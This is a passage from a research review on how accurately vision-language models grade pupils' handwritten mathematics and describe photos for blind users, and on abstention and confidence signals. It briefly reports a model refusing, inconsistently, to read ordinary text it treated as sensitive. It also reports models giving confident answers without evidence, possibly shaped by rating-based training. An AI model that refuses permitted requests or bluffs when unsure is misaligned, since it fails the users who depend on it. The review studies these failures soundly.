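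Pupils who make mistakes might also submit messier pictures. To check whether this explained the gap, one of the researchers neatly redrew 336 answers on a digital canvas, keeping everything where the pupil had put it. Accuracy generally rose, but the gap remained for all four models tested. It shrank from 10.0 to 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.5 to 4.3 for GPT-5, but grew slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 8.9 to 9.6. Messiness may therefore explain part of the gap for some models, but not most of it overall.

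A third explanation is that models tend to describe correct work instead of what the pupil drew. One pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model answered that there were nine, the number in a correct drawing. This resembles over-correction in transcription, but applies to whole drawings. Among the wrong descriptions of flawed work that the researchers could check in this way, 29% to 35% matched what most pupils with correct work had done, so this tendency can't account for all the errors.

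The models judged the correctness of students' work better when the researchers added a teacher's description of it to the request. This comparison left out images whose descriptions revealed whether the work was correct. Even with the descriptions, the models did worse on questions about mistakes than they did on other kinds of question without descriptions. A description that the model had written itself helped almost as much as the teacher's, which is a reason to have a model describe the work before grading it.

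Vision-language models made errors even on yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a pupil had put the decimal point in the right place, for example, some models were right little more than half the time. Some reported mistakes that weren't there, while others overlooked real ones, and this tendency could change from one version of a company's model to the next.

### Why struggling pupils bear more of the errors

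There are only a few common ways to solve a school problem correctly but many ways to get it wrong, so correct work looks more like a model's training data. A model that defaults to the standard solution will therefore often be right about the strongest pupils' work, even if its output depends little on what they wrote.

A model's overall accuracy can hide how often it misjudges the work of students who made mistakes. Suppose a model judges correct work accurately 95% of the time and flawed work 60% of the time (both figures are invented). In a class of 30 where six pupils made mistakes, it would be right 88% of the time, but those six pupils, a fifth of the class, would receive two-thirds of the wrong verdicts.

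If a model overlooks a pupil's misunderstanding, the pupil may get a higher mark but no explanation, and the teacher won't know that one is needed. Lucy and colleagues estimate that 85% of the images came from schools that receive federal money to support low-income pupils. They warn that rushed use of these models could widen existing gaps in achievement.

During 2025, newer models narrowed the gap between correct and flawed work only a little, except at OpenAI:

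| Developer | Earlier model | Gap in points | Later model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | GPT-5 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, released in the same month as GPT-4.1, had a gap of only 6.1 points. Much of OpenAI's apparent progress may therefore come from models that reason at length before answering, rather than from steady improvement over time. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons.

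### Near-perfect marking of strong students

Song and colleagues found much better overall agreement, but it was uneven in the same way. They used answers from Advanced Placement Calculus, a college-level exam for American high-school students. For each part of a question, the College Board, which runs the exam, publishes sample answers from one strong, one middling and one weak performer, with the official marks. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 (December 2024 version) images of 408 of these answers and the official rubric, but no worked solution. They had the model mark each answer seven times and used the median mark.

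The model matched the official mark on 83% of the answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88. It matched on 135 of 136 answers from strong students, but on only 102 of 136 from each of the middling and weak groups.

Most of the errors favoured the student. The model gave too many marks to 52 answers and too few to 17. It gave at least one mark to 27 of the 89 answers whose official mark was zero. Song and colleagues note that leniency towards strong students may be hidden, since an answer that deserves full marks can't be given more. But the model hardly ever gave strong students too few marks, so its marks for them really were more accurate.

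Four answers worth zero each received at least three marks from the model in one or more runs. In one, the model sometimes gave credit for work the student had scribbled out. The other three contained scattered, ambiguous notation, in which the model found fragments that looked valid. Telling the model to judge the response as a whole brought these three back to zero without reducing agreement on well-written answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the instruction after seeing the failures, so the instruction needs testing on new scripts.

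### Leniency and severity

The same model can grade more harshly or more leniently depending on the prompt. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, mark 28 discrete mathematics exams. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. It proved too harsh, so they added a liberal prompt that told the models to give credit for valid ideas expressed imperfectly.

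The liberal prompt brought every configuration closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0, which is still large given that the human totals spanned only about 30 marks. But its totals also put the students in a less accurate order, with their correlation with the human totals falling from 0.58 to 0.34.

Sapkota and Murshed introduced the liberal prompt after seeing harsh marks on this exam, so the improvement may not carry over to another exam. They also don't claim that it would apply to handwritten work. "Mark strictly" and "be generous with partial credit" are marking policies with measurable effects, and schools should choose between them deliberately.

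Leniency also depends on the type of question. In Khrulev's benchmark, which has 122 scripts and seven models from 2025 or earlier, o4-mini gave answers on trigonometric equations an average of 1.48 marks out of 2, while experts gave 0.95. It was too harsh on number theory, where it averaged 1.75 out of 4 and the experts 2.06. On plane geometry its average matched the experts' at 1.20, but it gave the right mark to only a third of the scripts. Each type had only 15 to 21 scripts, so these figures are rough, but they show why adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks can't correct a model's grading.

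Some models avoid extreme marks. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported that three leading systems, which marked more than 750 psychology essays, routinely scored the best work too low and the weakest too high. This can leave a class average unchanged while the best students lose their top grades. The systems also gave too much weight to linguistic features, which may matter less in algebra.

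### A model trained to find mistakes

General-purpose models learn mostly from correct mathematics, so one remedy is to train a model on students' mistakes. In *VEHME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The trained model, also called VEHME, receives a question, a reference answer and an image of the student's solution. It predicts whether the solution is correct and, if not, where the mistake is.

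The training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate assessments written by QwQ-32B, a larger model that is good at checking mathematics. It then practised by writing several assessments of the same solution. Each one earned a point for the right verdict and another for correctly locating the mistake, with smaller adjustments for length and repetition. The training made an assessment more likely or less likely according to

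advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

so the model learned from its better attempts. A separate program drew boxes around the lines of mathematics to help with slanted handwriting.

On Korean school mathematics, the training raised the share of correct verdicts from 47% to 73%, the same as GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 75%. The share of mistakes located correctly rose from 38% to 61%. Without the second stage of training, the verdicts were no better than the original model's. A school or exam board could run a model of this size on its own computers, so a gain this large is useful even though the comparison models are now old.

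The results were weaker on FERMAT, the set of copied-out solutions with planted mistakes. VEHME correctly located 32% of the mistakes, against 64% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. VEHME gave the right verdict on 63% of solutions. About 85% of the solutions in FERMAT contain a mistake, so a program that marked every solution as incorrect would have scored higher than VEHME and every other model in the comparison.

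The figures for locating mistakes also depend heavily on QwQ-32B. It generated the examples for the first stage of training, judged VEHME's explanations during the second, and judged the final test. VEHME may have learned to locate mistakes in ways that QwQ-32B would mark correct but a teacher wouldn't.

### What the designs have in common

The headline scores in these studies measure different tasks:

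| Study | What the model receives besides the student's work | What it returns | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henkel and colleagues, arithmetic | The printed questions | Right or wrong | 95% correct |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Korean mathematics | Question and reference answer | Right or wrong, and where the mistake is | 75% correct verdicts |
| Khrulev | Question and level descriptions, sometimes with the answer or a full solution | One mark out of 2, 3 or 4 | 57% exact agreement |
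| Song and colleagues | Official rubric | A decision on each criterion and a total | 83% exact agreement |
| Schaus and Ronval | Printed question and yes-or-no criteria | A decision on each criterion, which software adds up | Totals within 4.7% of the maximum, on average |

Guessing gets about half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct when right and wrong answers are equally common, but it gets a much smaller share of marks correct on a scale from zero to four. The two studies that use separate criteria report closer agreement than Khrulev, who uses level descriptions. This fits the idea that small, explicit decisions are easier to get right, but the studies also differ in their models, exams and students. None of the five studies compares the two kinds of rubric on the same scripts.

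How the rubric is prepared probably matters as well. Schaus and Ronval used a language model to expand the examiners' brief notes into self-contained criteria, then adjusted the wording on four or five scripts per question. Adding marked examples to the prompt is less dependable. When Tonmoy and colleagues tried it, kappa fell in every configuration that produced usable marks.

### The newest results

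The Belgian exam is the best evidence on current models, and its results are mostly favourable to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's marks ranged from an average of 3.4% of the maximum too low in trigonometry to 1.1% too high in calculus. Some of the apparent severity may come from errors in the examiners' marks. Students who reviewed their scripts had reported clerical errors that cost them marks, but never errors in their favour, so the official totals were probably slightly too high.

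Gemini also showed little sign of favouring weak or strong students in calculus. Schaus and Ronval fitted a line to the totals, which showed Gemini giving about half a mark too many across the 50-mark scale. GLM was much more lenient, especially with weaker scripts. Its fitted line predicts an average of about 15.6 marks for students the examiners gave 10, and 43.5 for those they gave 40. Random error in marks flattens a fitted line, which explains part of the extra leniency towards weaker scripts. But Schaus and Ronval also read GLM's justifications and found that it tended to accept steps that merely resembled the right formula.

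GLM's leniency affected who passed. GLM's pass-or-fail results differed from the examiners' for about 100 of the 437 calculus candidates, and Gemini's differed for about 48. Across the four subjects, nearly all the scripts on which Gemini's result differed were close to the pass mark.

These results don't show that the gap in DrawEduMath has closed. A fitted line shows whether a model is generous or harsh on average, so individual errors could still be larger for weak students. The candidates were prospective engineers answering university-level questions, while DrawEduMath contains children's drawings. Schaus also developed the grading software used in the study.

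The evidence on feedback is more limited. When given a trigonometry answer and five pieces of feedback it had written for different students, Gemini picked the matching one 90% of the time. The feedback was therefore specific to each student's work, but it could still have been wrong, because Gemini could make the same mistake about a step both when writing the feedback and when matching it to the answer.

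## Errors in describing photographs taken by blind people

Schools can give a model flat, evenly lit scans, but a blind person who wants to know what is in a tin has to photograph it without seeing whether the label is sharp or in the frame. An app then describes the photo, the person often asks about a detail, and the app answers. Errors can arise at any of these steps, even when the earlier ones went well.

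### Blur, framing and rotation

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how photo quality affects captions. They used 1,859 photos from the VizWiz collection, each showing one household product. Of these, 729 had no flaws and 1,130 had at least one, such as blur, a label partly outside the frame, or a product lying on its side. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models from 2024 each wrote one caption per photo. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety, such as light red kidney beans from Great Value, without a serious error. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them.

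| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

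GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect on clean photos but wrong on one flawed photo in four. People could still recognise the products in the flawed photos, because Garg and colleagues kept only photos that at least three of five crowd workers could describe and removed any product they couldn't identify themselves. Because people supplied the correct answers, the test can't measure how often a sighted volunteer would have made a mistake.

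The researchers also estimated the effect of each flaw separately. Across the four models, blur did the most harm, cutting the odds of a correct caption by 88%. Bad framing cut them by 85% and rotation by 80%. These figures sound worse than the table because odds are not the same as accuracy. If p is the probability of a correct caption, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

For GPT-4.1, the fitted odds of being correct on a clean photo are about 38 to 1, or 97% accuracy. Cutting those odds by 88% leaves about 4.5 to 1, or 82% accuracy.

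A second flaw reduces accuracy less than the first. If the effects of blur and bad framing multiplied, GPT-4.1 would get about 41% of photos with both flaws right, but it got 71% right. When blur has already made the small print unreadable, cutting off part of the label removes less readable text.

The models often filled gaps with plausible guesses. One photo showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three models called it Pepsi. GPT-4.1 and Gemini guessed correctly on a bag of Tide Pods with only parts of the name visible. A user could not tell from the wording of the captions which guesses were wrong.

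Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photo as sliced strawberries in syrup, while Llama called it tomato soup and Molmo called it turkey chili. Small changes in the camera's aim could affect whether models recognized a product. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photo that cut off half of the "M". Three of them identified it in a second photo that was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M".

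### Curved cans and nutrition panels

Curved labels on their own had no significant effect, which is surprising because people who use these apps complain about bottles and cans. In clean photos, GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of products with curved labels and 98.3% of products with neither a curved label nor a large block of text.

Large blocks of text, such as nutrition panels and recipes on the backs of boxes, cut the odds of a correct caption by 44%. Molmo had the most trouble with them. Its accuracy on clean photos fell from 87% to 73%, though only 30 photos were of this kind. Garg and colleagues suspect that models focus on the readable text and neglect the rest of the packaging. Molmo, for instance, misidentified a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic. In badly framed photos, a text panel could help, probably because it described a product whose name was out of view.

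The combination of text and a curved surface appeared to be the hardest for some models. Gemini was correct on seven of the nine clean photos of this kind (78%), but this is a small sample.

These results are consistent with the complaints, because the test covered only identifying the product, and its name is usually in large print on the front. One person in the researchers' survey had trouble with a different task, reading the instructions that run around an eye-drop bottle. Garg and colleagues left expiry dates and ingredient lists out of their test because they could not reliably check them. GPT-4.1's score of 98.5% therefore shows that it could name a product in a clear photo, but is little evidence of whether it could read the dose or the allergens.

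Older evidence suggests that small print on curved surfaces is much harder to read. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* cites a study by Granquist and colleagues in which two reading tools, Seeing AI and OrCam, read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Garg and colleagues cite a separate finding that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible at all.

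In a March 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of 86 respondents said they mostly or almost always used AI alone to read medicine labels. All 86 respondents already used AI to describe images, so the share among blind people in general may be lower.

The photos are at least six years old, and newer phones may focus better. Newer models also read text better, and GPT-6 Astra does about as well as people on standard text-reading tests. It may not do as well on a blurred photo of a tin, since GPT-4.1's accuracy was 24 points lower on flawed photos than on clean ones.

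### Getting a usable photo

About two-thirds of those who answered the survey question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of using these apps. Most needed two or three photos, and nearly half spent two to four minutes getting the information they wanted.

The apps give feedback to help users take better photos. Seeing AI beeps as a barcode comes into view. Fourteen people praised the beeps, while 27 had mixed or bad experiences with them. Be My AI gives feedback after the user takes the photo, and 26 of the 47 people who discussed this feedback were positive about it. A common complaint was that the app reported a bad photo without explaining how to fix it. Only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough.

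In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem among 11 blind people who used Be My AI for five laboratory tasks each and then for ten days in daily life, 418 interactions in all. When participants asked how to take a better picture, the app gave general tips, such as lighting the room well and holding the camera steady, but the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or partly out of the frame. One participant followed the app's advice and tried many angles and distances with a bottle, but never got a clear picture.

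When the needed information was missing or unreadable, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. Live camera guidance, as in Google's Guided Vision, is meant to shorten this process.

### Good descriptions, worse answers

Vision-language models can answer incorrectly even when the photo is usable. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Participants made 551 diary entries, 375 of which included a follow-up conversation.

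The researchers gave a description three points if it had no hallucinations, two points if it had one, and one point if it had more than one. The average score was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions had no hallucinations.

The follow-up answers were much worse. This table covers the 549 questions that the photos contained enough evidence to answer:

| Result | All questions (549) | Questions about text and graphics (156) |
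|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly correct, nothing false | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Some or all of the answer false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Refused | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 4.0% | 6.4% |

These percentages include questions that the app didn't answer, but someone who has just heard an answer needs to know how often the app's answers are wrong. For text and graphics, 54 of the app's 118 answers (46%) contained something false.

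Many of the false details were hard to notice, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100 mg confused with 200 mg. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Errors with medicines can also be absurd. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant in research by the American Foundation for the Blind who asked an AI tool how to use a medicine. The tool's instructions were to chew four tablets twice a day, but the product was a tube of skin medication. The participant noticed at once, which would be much less likely with a wrong number of milligrams.

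The app answered 77% of questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, fully correctly, compared with 68% of requests to confirm something and 58% of requests to identify objects. About a third of its answers about the location of things contained errors, but there were only 21 such questions.

Whether the model refused to read text was a poor guide to whether the text was legible. It usually refused because it treated the content as sensitive. It read out one participant's letter, including salary details, but refused to read similar information for another. When the text was illegible, it tended to answer anyway, in the same confident style. The percentages in the table exclude a further 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the participants' photos.

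### Why the first description misleads

When a model describes a photograph, it selects which details to include. In a hypothetical example, a model reads the brand name on a medicine box correctly 99% of the time and the strength 85% of the time. A one-sentence description will probably give only the brand name, so the description will almost always be right. If the user then asks for the strength, the chance of an error rises from 1% to 15%, although the photo and the model are the same and the answer has the same tone.

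People also tend to ask about details the description left out, which are often small or hard to see. The scoring adds to the contrast, because a description lost points for false statements but not for omissions. The researchers didn't count a follow-up answer as fully correct if it omitted the requested detail.

The researchers offer a different explanation. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a plausible answer to an admission of doubt. The researchers also cite evidence that models become less reliable as conversations get longer. Both effects may be real, but the diary study can't separate them from the difference in what the model had to read. Researchers could test this directly by asking for the same detail of the same photo, once in the opening request and once after a description. If accuracy was equal, the conversation wouldn't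 be the cause.

The good descriptions may also make users less cautious. In the same team's earlier diary study of an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions earned the top score, though the scoring rules were somewhat different. On a common four-point scale, average trust rose from 2.4 in that study to 3.1 with GPT-4o. The descriptions improved enough to justify more trust in them, but not in the answers about small print.

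All 20 participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a current model would probably get more answers right. But any model that reads large print better than small print will probably still have some gap between its descriptions and its answers.

### Long answers from Be My AI

The app in the diary study kept its first descriptions to one sentence. Be My AI gives much longer ones, and in the version that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied, users couldn't attach a question to the first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before asking it. In a typical interaction during the ten days of daily use, the participant wrote or dictated 10 words and the app replied with 160.

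A long description may include the detail the user needs, but it contains more statements that could be wrong. If each statement were 99% likely to be right and errors were independent, a description with five statements would have no errors 95% of the time, and one with 40 statements only 67% of the time. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the descriptions in this way.

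The participants considered most interactions successful, including 83% of those with follow-up messages of up to 60 words. The 83% isn't comparable with the 63% in the GPT-4o diary study, because sighted researchers in that study checked the answers against the photos. A blind user can count an interaction as a success without knowing the answer was wrong. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were hard for them to check.

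Other errors were noticeable because they were implausible. The app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, which the participant knew was too old. It gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, then corrected itself when the participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99. The researchers couldn't tell whether the correction came from the picture or from the participant's question. The app had misplaced the decimal point, the same kind of error as reading 2.5 mg as 25 mg.

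The app also repeatedly left out whole sections of a large restaurant menu that one participant was trying to read. It tended to avoid estimating distances and sizes, such as the depth of snow. It gave positions relative to the photo, such as "top left of the image," which is little help to someone who can't see the image and wants to know where to reach.

In October, the press article *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported the study's finding about lengthy answers. The paper had appeared months earlier, and its participants had used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, so the findings may not apply to the app as it was that autumn.

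### Braille, assistive devices, languages and video

Tests built around tins and labels leave out other things that blind people need help with. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment, of whom 87% used or would use AI for visual assistance. Inaccuracy was a major concern, partly because respondents found answers hard to verify. They also reported trouble with handwriting, Braille, currency, signs and cluttered scenes.

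The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, then tested twelve open models, though not every model on every task. They chose models that didn't need too much computing power, most of them from 2024. The results are therefore better evidence about small models that people can run themselves than about the large commercial models behind popular apps.

| Task | Worst model | Best model |
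|---|---|---|
| Questions about photos, in English | 40.2% | 75.6% |
| The same task in 34 languages | 16.9% | 44.9% |
| Recognising everyday objects in video | 52.2% | 69.8% |
| Recognising assistive objects in video | 20.8% | 44.2% |
| Describing objects in video | 56.0% | 78.2% |
| Saying where objects are in video | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| Questions about objects that the video doesn't show | 7.7% | 17.7% |

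In videos from blind and low-vision people, even the best model recognised fewer than half of the assistive objects, such as Braille displays. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which warns a blind person that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. Assistive objects are rare in ordinary pictures, so models have probably had few examples to learn from.

For the language test, the researchers used software to translate 500 questions and their answers, with human checks. PaliGemma scored highest of the models in English (75.6%) but lowest across the 34 languages (16.9%). It had been trained on VizWiz questions, which probably raised its English score. Like another model trained on them, it often replied in English whatever the language of the question, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in English. Those answers would still fail a user who doesn't understand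 English. The models did little better in widely spoken languages than in rarer ones.

Seven of the eight models tested on Braille could barely read it. They scored between 2 and 10 at transcribing sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct text. The eighth, Qwen2-VL, scored 74. The test images were computer-drawn Braille with added flaws, and photos of raised dots on paper could be harder to read. Training Llama 3.2 on Braille sentences raised its score from about 9 to 86, and most of the improvement came from the first 30,000 examples.

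The lowest scores in the table are for questions about objects that weren't in the video. The correct response was that the video didn't contain enough information, but most models nearly always gave a definite answer. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, though no parcel was visible.

In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The published tests support a narrower claim, because they measured whether the models answered when they shouldn't have, but not how confident each answer sounded.

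### Live guidance and street crossing

Unlike a label, a street can change while the user listens to the answer. A model could correctly report that the road is clear, but the report could be out of date before the user hears it. At 300 words a minute, a ten-word message takes two seconds to hear, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. Checking each statement against the frame it describes would miss this error.

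Live guidance also has to include warnings about hazards the person hasn't asked about. Someone who asks where a shop's entrance is needs to hear about the open cellar door on the way. A cyclist approaching from the side may not be in the picture, because a phone camera shows only what is in front of it.

Even a low error rate could be unacceptable at a crossing. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time about whether it is safe to cross, and someone relies on it ten times a day. It would make about 36 mistakes a year. If half of them were advice to wait when the road was clear, they would delay the person by a few minutes, but the other 18 or so would send the person into traffic.

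People use photo apps to find their way around, though Be My AI isn't meant as a mobility aid, according to its terms. Nearly 10% of the everyday interactions in the Maryland study included questions about where things were or how they were positioned. One participant trusted the app to tell her whether a pavement was clear, but another wouldn't use it in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. Finding an exit indoors is less risky, since a cane or an outstretched hand can reveal a wrong direction before it does much harm.

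There is less direct evidence on live guidance than on photos. According to *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, exploratory studies by Chang and colleagues found that live systems running on GPT-4o handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when the scene was changing and users wanted spatial guidance. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not test navigation, but the best model in their study answered only 64% of questions about where objects were.

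Models released in 2026 still misjudge space, as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did in Dan's *CueClash* test. The test used static, computer-drawn scenes with no traffic, so it left out much of what makes crossing a real street difficult.

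## Declining to answer and passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, instead of guessing when the image does not give enough evidence. If it can't make out a decimal point, it can tell a blind user that a medicine's strength is unreadable, or leave a student's answer for a teacher. Abstention helps only if the system can identify the answers that are likely to be wrong.

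### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself and does not pass to a person. Risk is the error rate among those cases. If a system gets C answers right and E wrong out of N cases, and abstains on the rest, the formulas in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) are

coverage = (C + E) / N

risk = E / (C + E)

Suppose a model marks 1,000 scripts and gets 50 wrong. The school sends 100 scripts to a teacher, including 30 of the 50, and keeps the model's marks for the other 900, of which 20 are wrong. Coverage (the share of scripts that keep the model's mark) is 90%, and risk (the share of those marks that are wrong) falls from 5% to 2.2%. If the school had chosen the 100 scripts at random, they would have included about five errors, and the risk would have stayed at 5%.

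Flagging more scripts lowers the risk further but takes more of the teacher's time, and each further batch usually contains fewer errors. If the next 100 scripts contained eight errors, the risk would fall to 12 in 800, or 1.5%. The last few errors tend to be ones the model made confidently, so finding them could mean rereading almost every script.

The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970. In one version, a correct answer is worth 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and an abstention counts as zero. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected value of

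p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so the system should answer only if p is greater than τ. If a wrong answer about the colour of a shirt is as bad as a right one is good, τ is 0.5. If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, τ is 0.99. An app with the same threshold for both questions will be too cautious about shirts or too bold about medicines.

Models' estimates of p are inaccurate, so developers usually choose the threshold by testing it on answers people have already marked, as *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that picks the lowest threshold at which a pessimistic estimate of the risk stays below a target, and allows for the greater chance of a lucky result when many thresholds are tried. Its guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the test answers, which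 may not be true of next year's exam.

Results from automated marking of text answers vary widely. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) accepted the machine's marks on 35% to 65% of short answers, depending on the dataset, and kappa on those answers was at least 0.80. *CHiLLER* (2026) caught 75% of the large marking errors by sending 16.1% of 180 answers to teachers, though a test this small can have contained at most a few dozen such errors.

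Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, got much lower coverage from seven open models that they had not trained for marking. When at most 10% of the automatic marks were allowed to be wrong, the larger models could mark an average of 31% of answers to one set of science questions, and less than 4% of long chemistry answers.

### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own stated confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a confidence from 1 to 10 with each verdict and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Its average calibration error was 0.166, lower than the 0.229 for agreement between repeated answers and the 0.235 for word probabilities. For choosing which answers to flag, however, discrimination matters more, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence averaged only 0.57 to 0.64 on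 this measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Asking models to state their confidence worked poorly on damaged photos. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) collected 3,800 answers from two small models about photos with six kinds of degradation. Qwen2-VL 2B stated the same confidence every time, and SmolVLM seldom gave a usable figure.

A single figure also combines two kinds of doubt. A model may be sure of its algebra but unsure of the digit it started from. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore trains models to state one confidence for what they saw (v) and another for their reasoning (r), then combines them as

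confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.4 and r = 0.95, the result is 0.56, while a plain average would be 0.68. The formula gives more weight to the lower value, so confident reasoning can't fully make up for a doubtful reading.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this training lowered calibration error but did not tie the stated confidence more closely to the steps behind the answer. The connection was weakest for the visual steps. A model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right about a type of question, without detecting that a particular photo is unreadable.

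### Word probabilities

Developers can also use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, if the provider makes them available, but combining them is difficult. In the medicine-box example, the model gives "25" a probability of 55%, but it may give the other words in "Each tablet contains 25 mg" probabilities near 100%. Averaging over the five words would then give about 91% and hide the uncertainty about "25", which the lowest probability would show.

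*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that the lowest token probability in a field separated correct readings from wrong ones well, with a discrimination of 0.92 to 0.97. The first token's probability was much less useful, because a misread digit is often not the first one. When the researchers required a probability of at least 0.99 in every field, they caught 97.2% of the wrong pages. Of the 2,702 pages that passed, 19 (0.7%) were wrong. In a second task, which included landowners' details, only 0.6% of pages had owner details that met the threshold, so staff had to review nearly every record in full.

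That model had been trained on these records, and the signal can be much weaker elsewhere. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) compared the probabilities of the two most likely tokens in transcripts of old manuscripts and flagged tokens where the two were close. This caught only 236 of 941 wrong tokens, because the model was confident about the rest.

In the tests on degraded photos, word probabilities detected errors far better than stated confidence did, with a discrimination of up to 0.99. Both signals failed on severely underexposed photos, where accuracy collapsed but neither signal fell.

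*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning can also distort word probabilities in vision-language models. Once a model has written a paragraph arguing that a student deserves the mark, it is almost certain to answer "yes", whether or not the argument is sound. In text tests, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that a higher answer probability from Qwen3 8B meant the answer was more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

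### Agreement between repeated answers

A developer can run the same request several times with sampling on and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. If four of five runs award a mark, the confidence is 0.8.

Comparing a model's repeated answers cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. GPT-6 Astra's three different ring counts would have triggered a flag, but its three readings of "cirto" as "grito" would have passed with full confidence.

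When models mark student work, they often give an answer the same wrong mark every time. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran every model five times on each answer, and all five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases. Accuracy averaged only 69% to 78%, depending on the dataset and the size of the models. Even if every split result was wrong, at least half of the wrong marks came from cases where all five runs agreed.

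*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and also with sampling off. Althoubi cites the paper's result for one agreement-based detector, which had a discrimination of 0.88 on other errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on self-consistent ones. It did worse than chance because the model repeats these errors more consistently than some of its correct answers.

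Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. For each problem, the measure was the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. Three different ring counts give a C of 0, and three readings of "grito" give a C of 1. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it is still worth using, but their remaining errors were harder to find by asking again.

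Those experiments used text, but Dan's scenes with misleading layouts point the same way for images.

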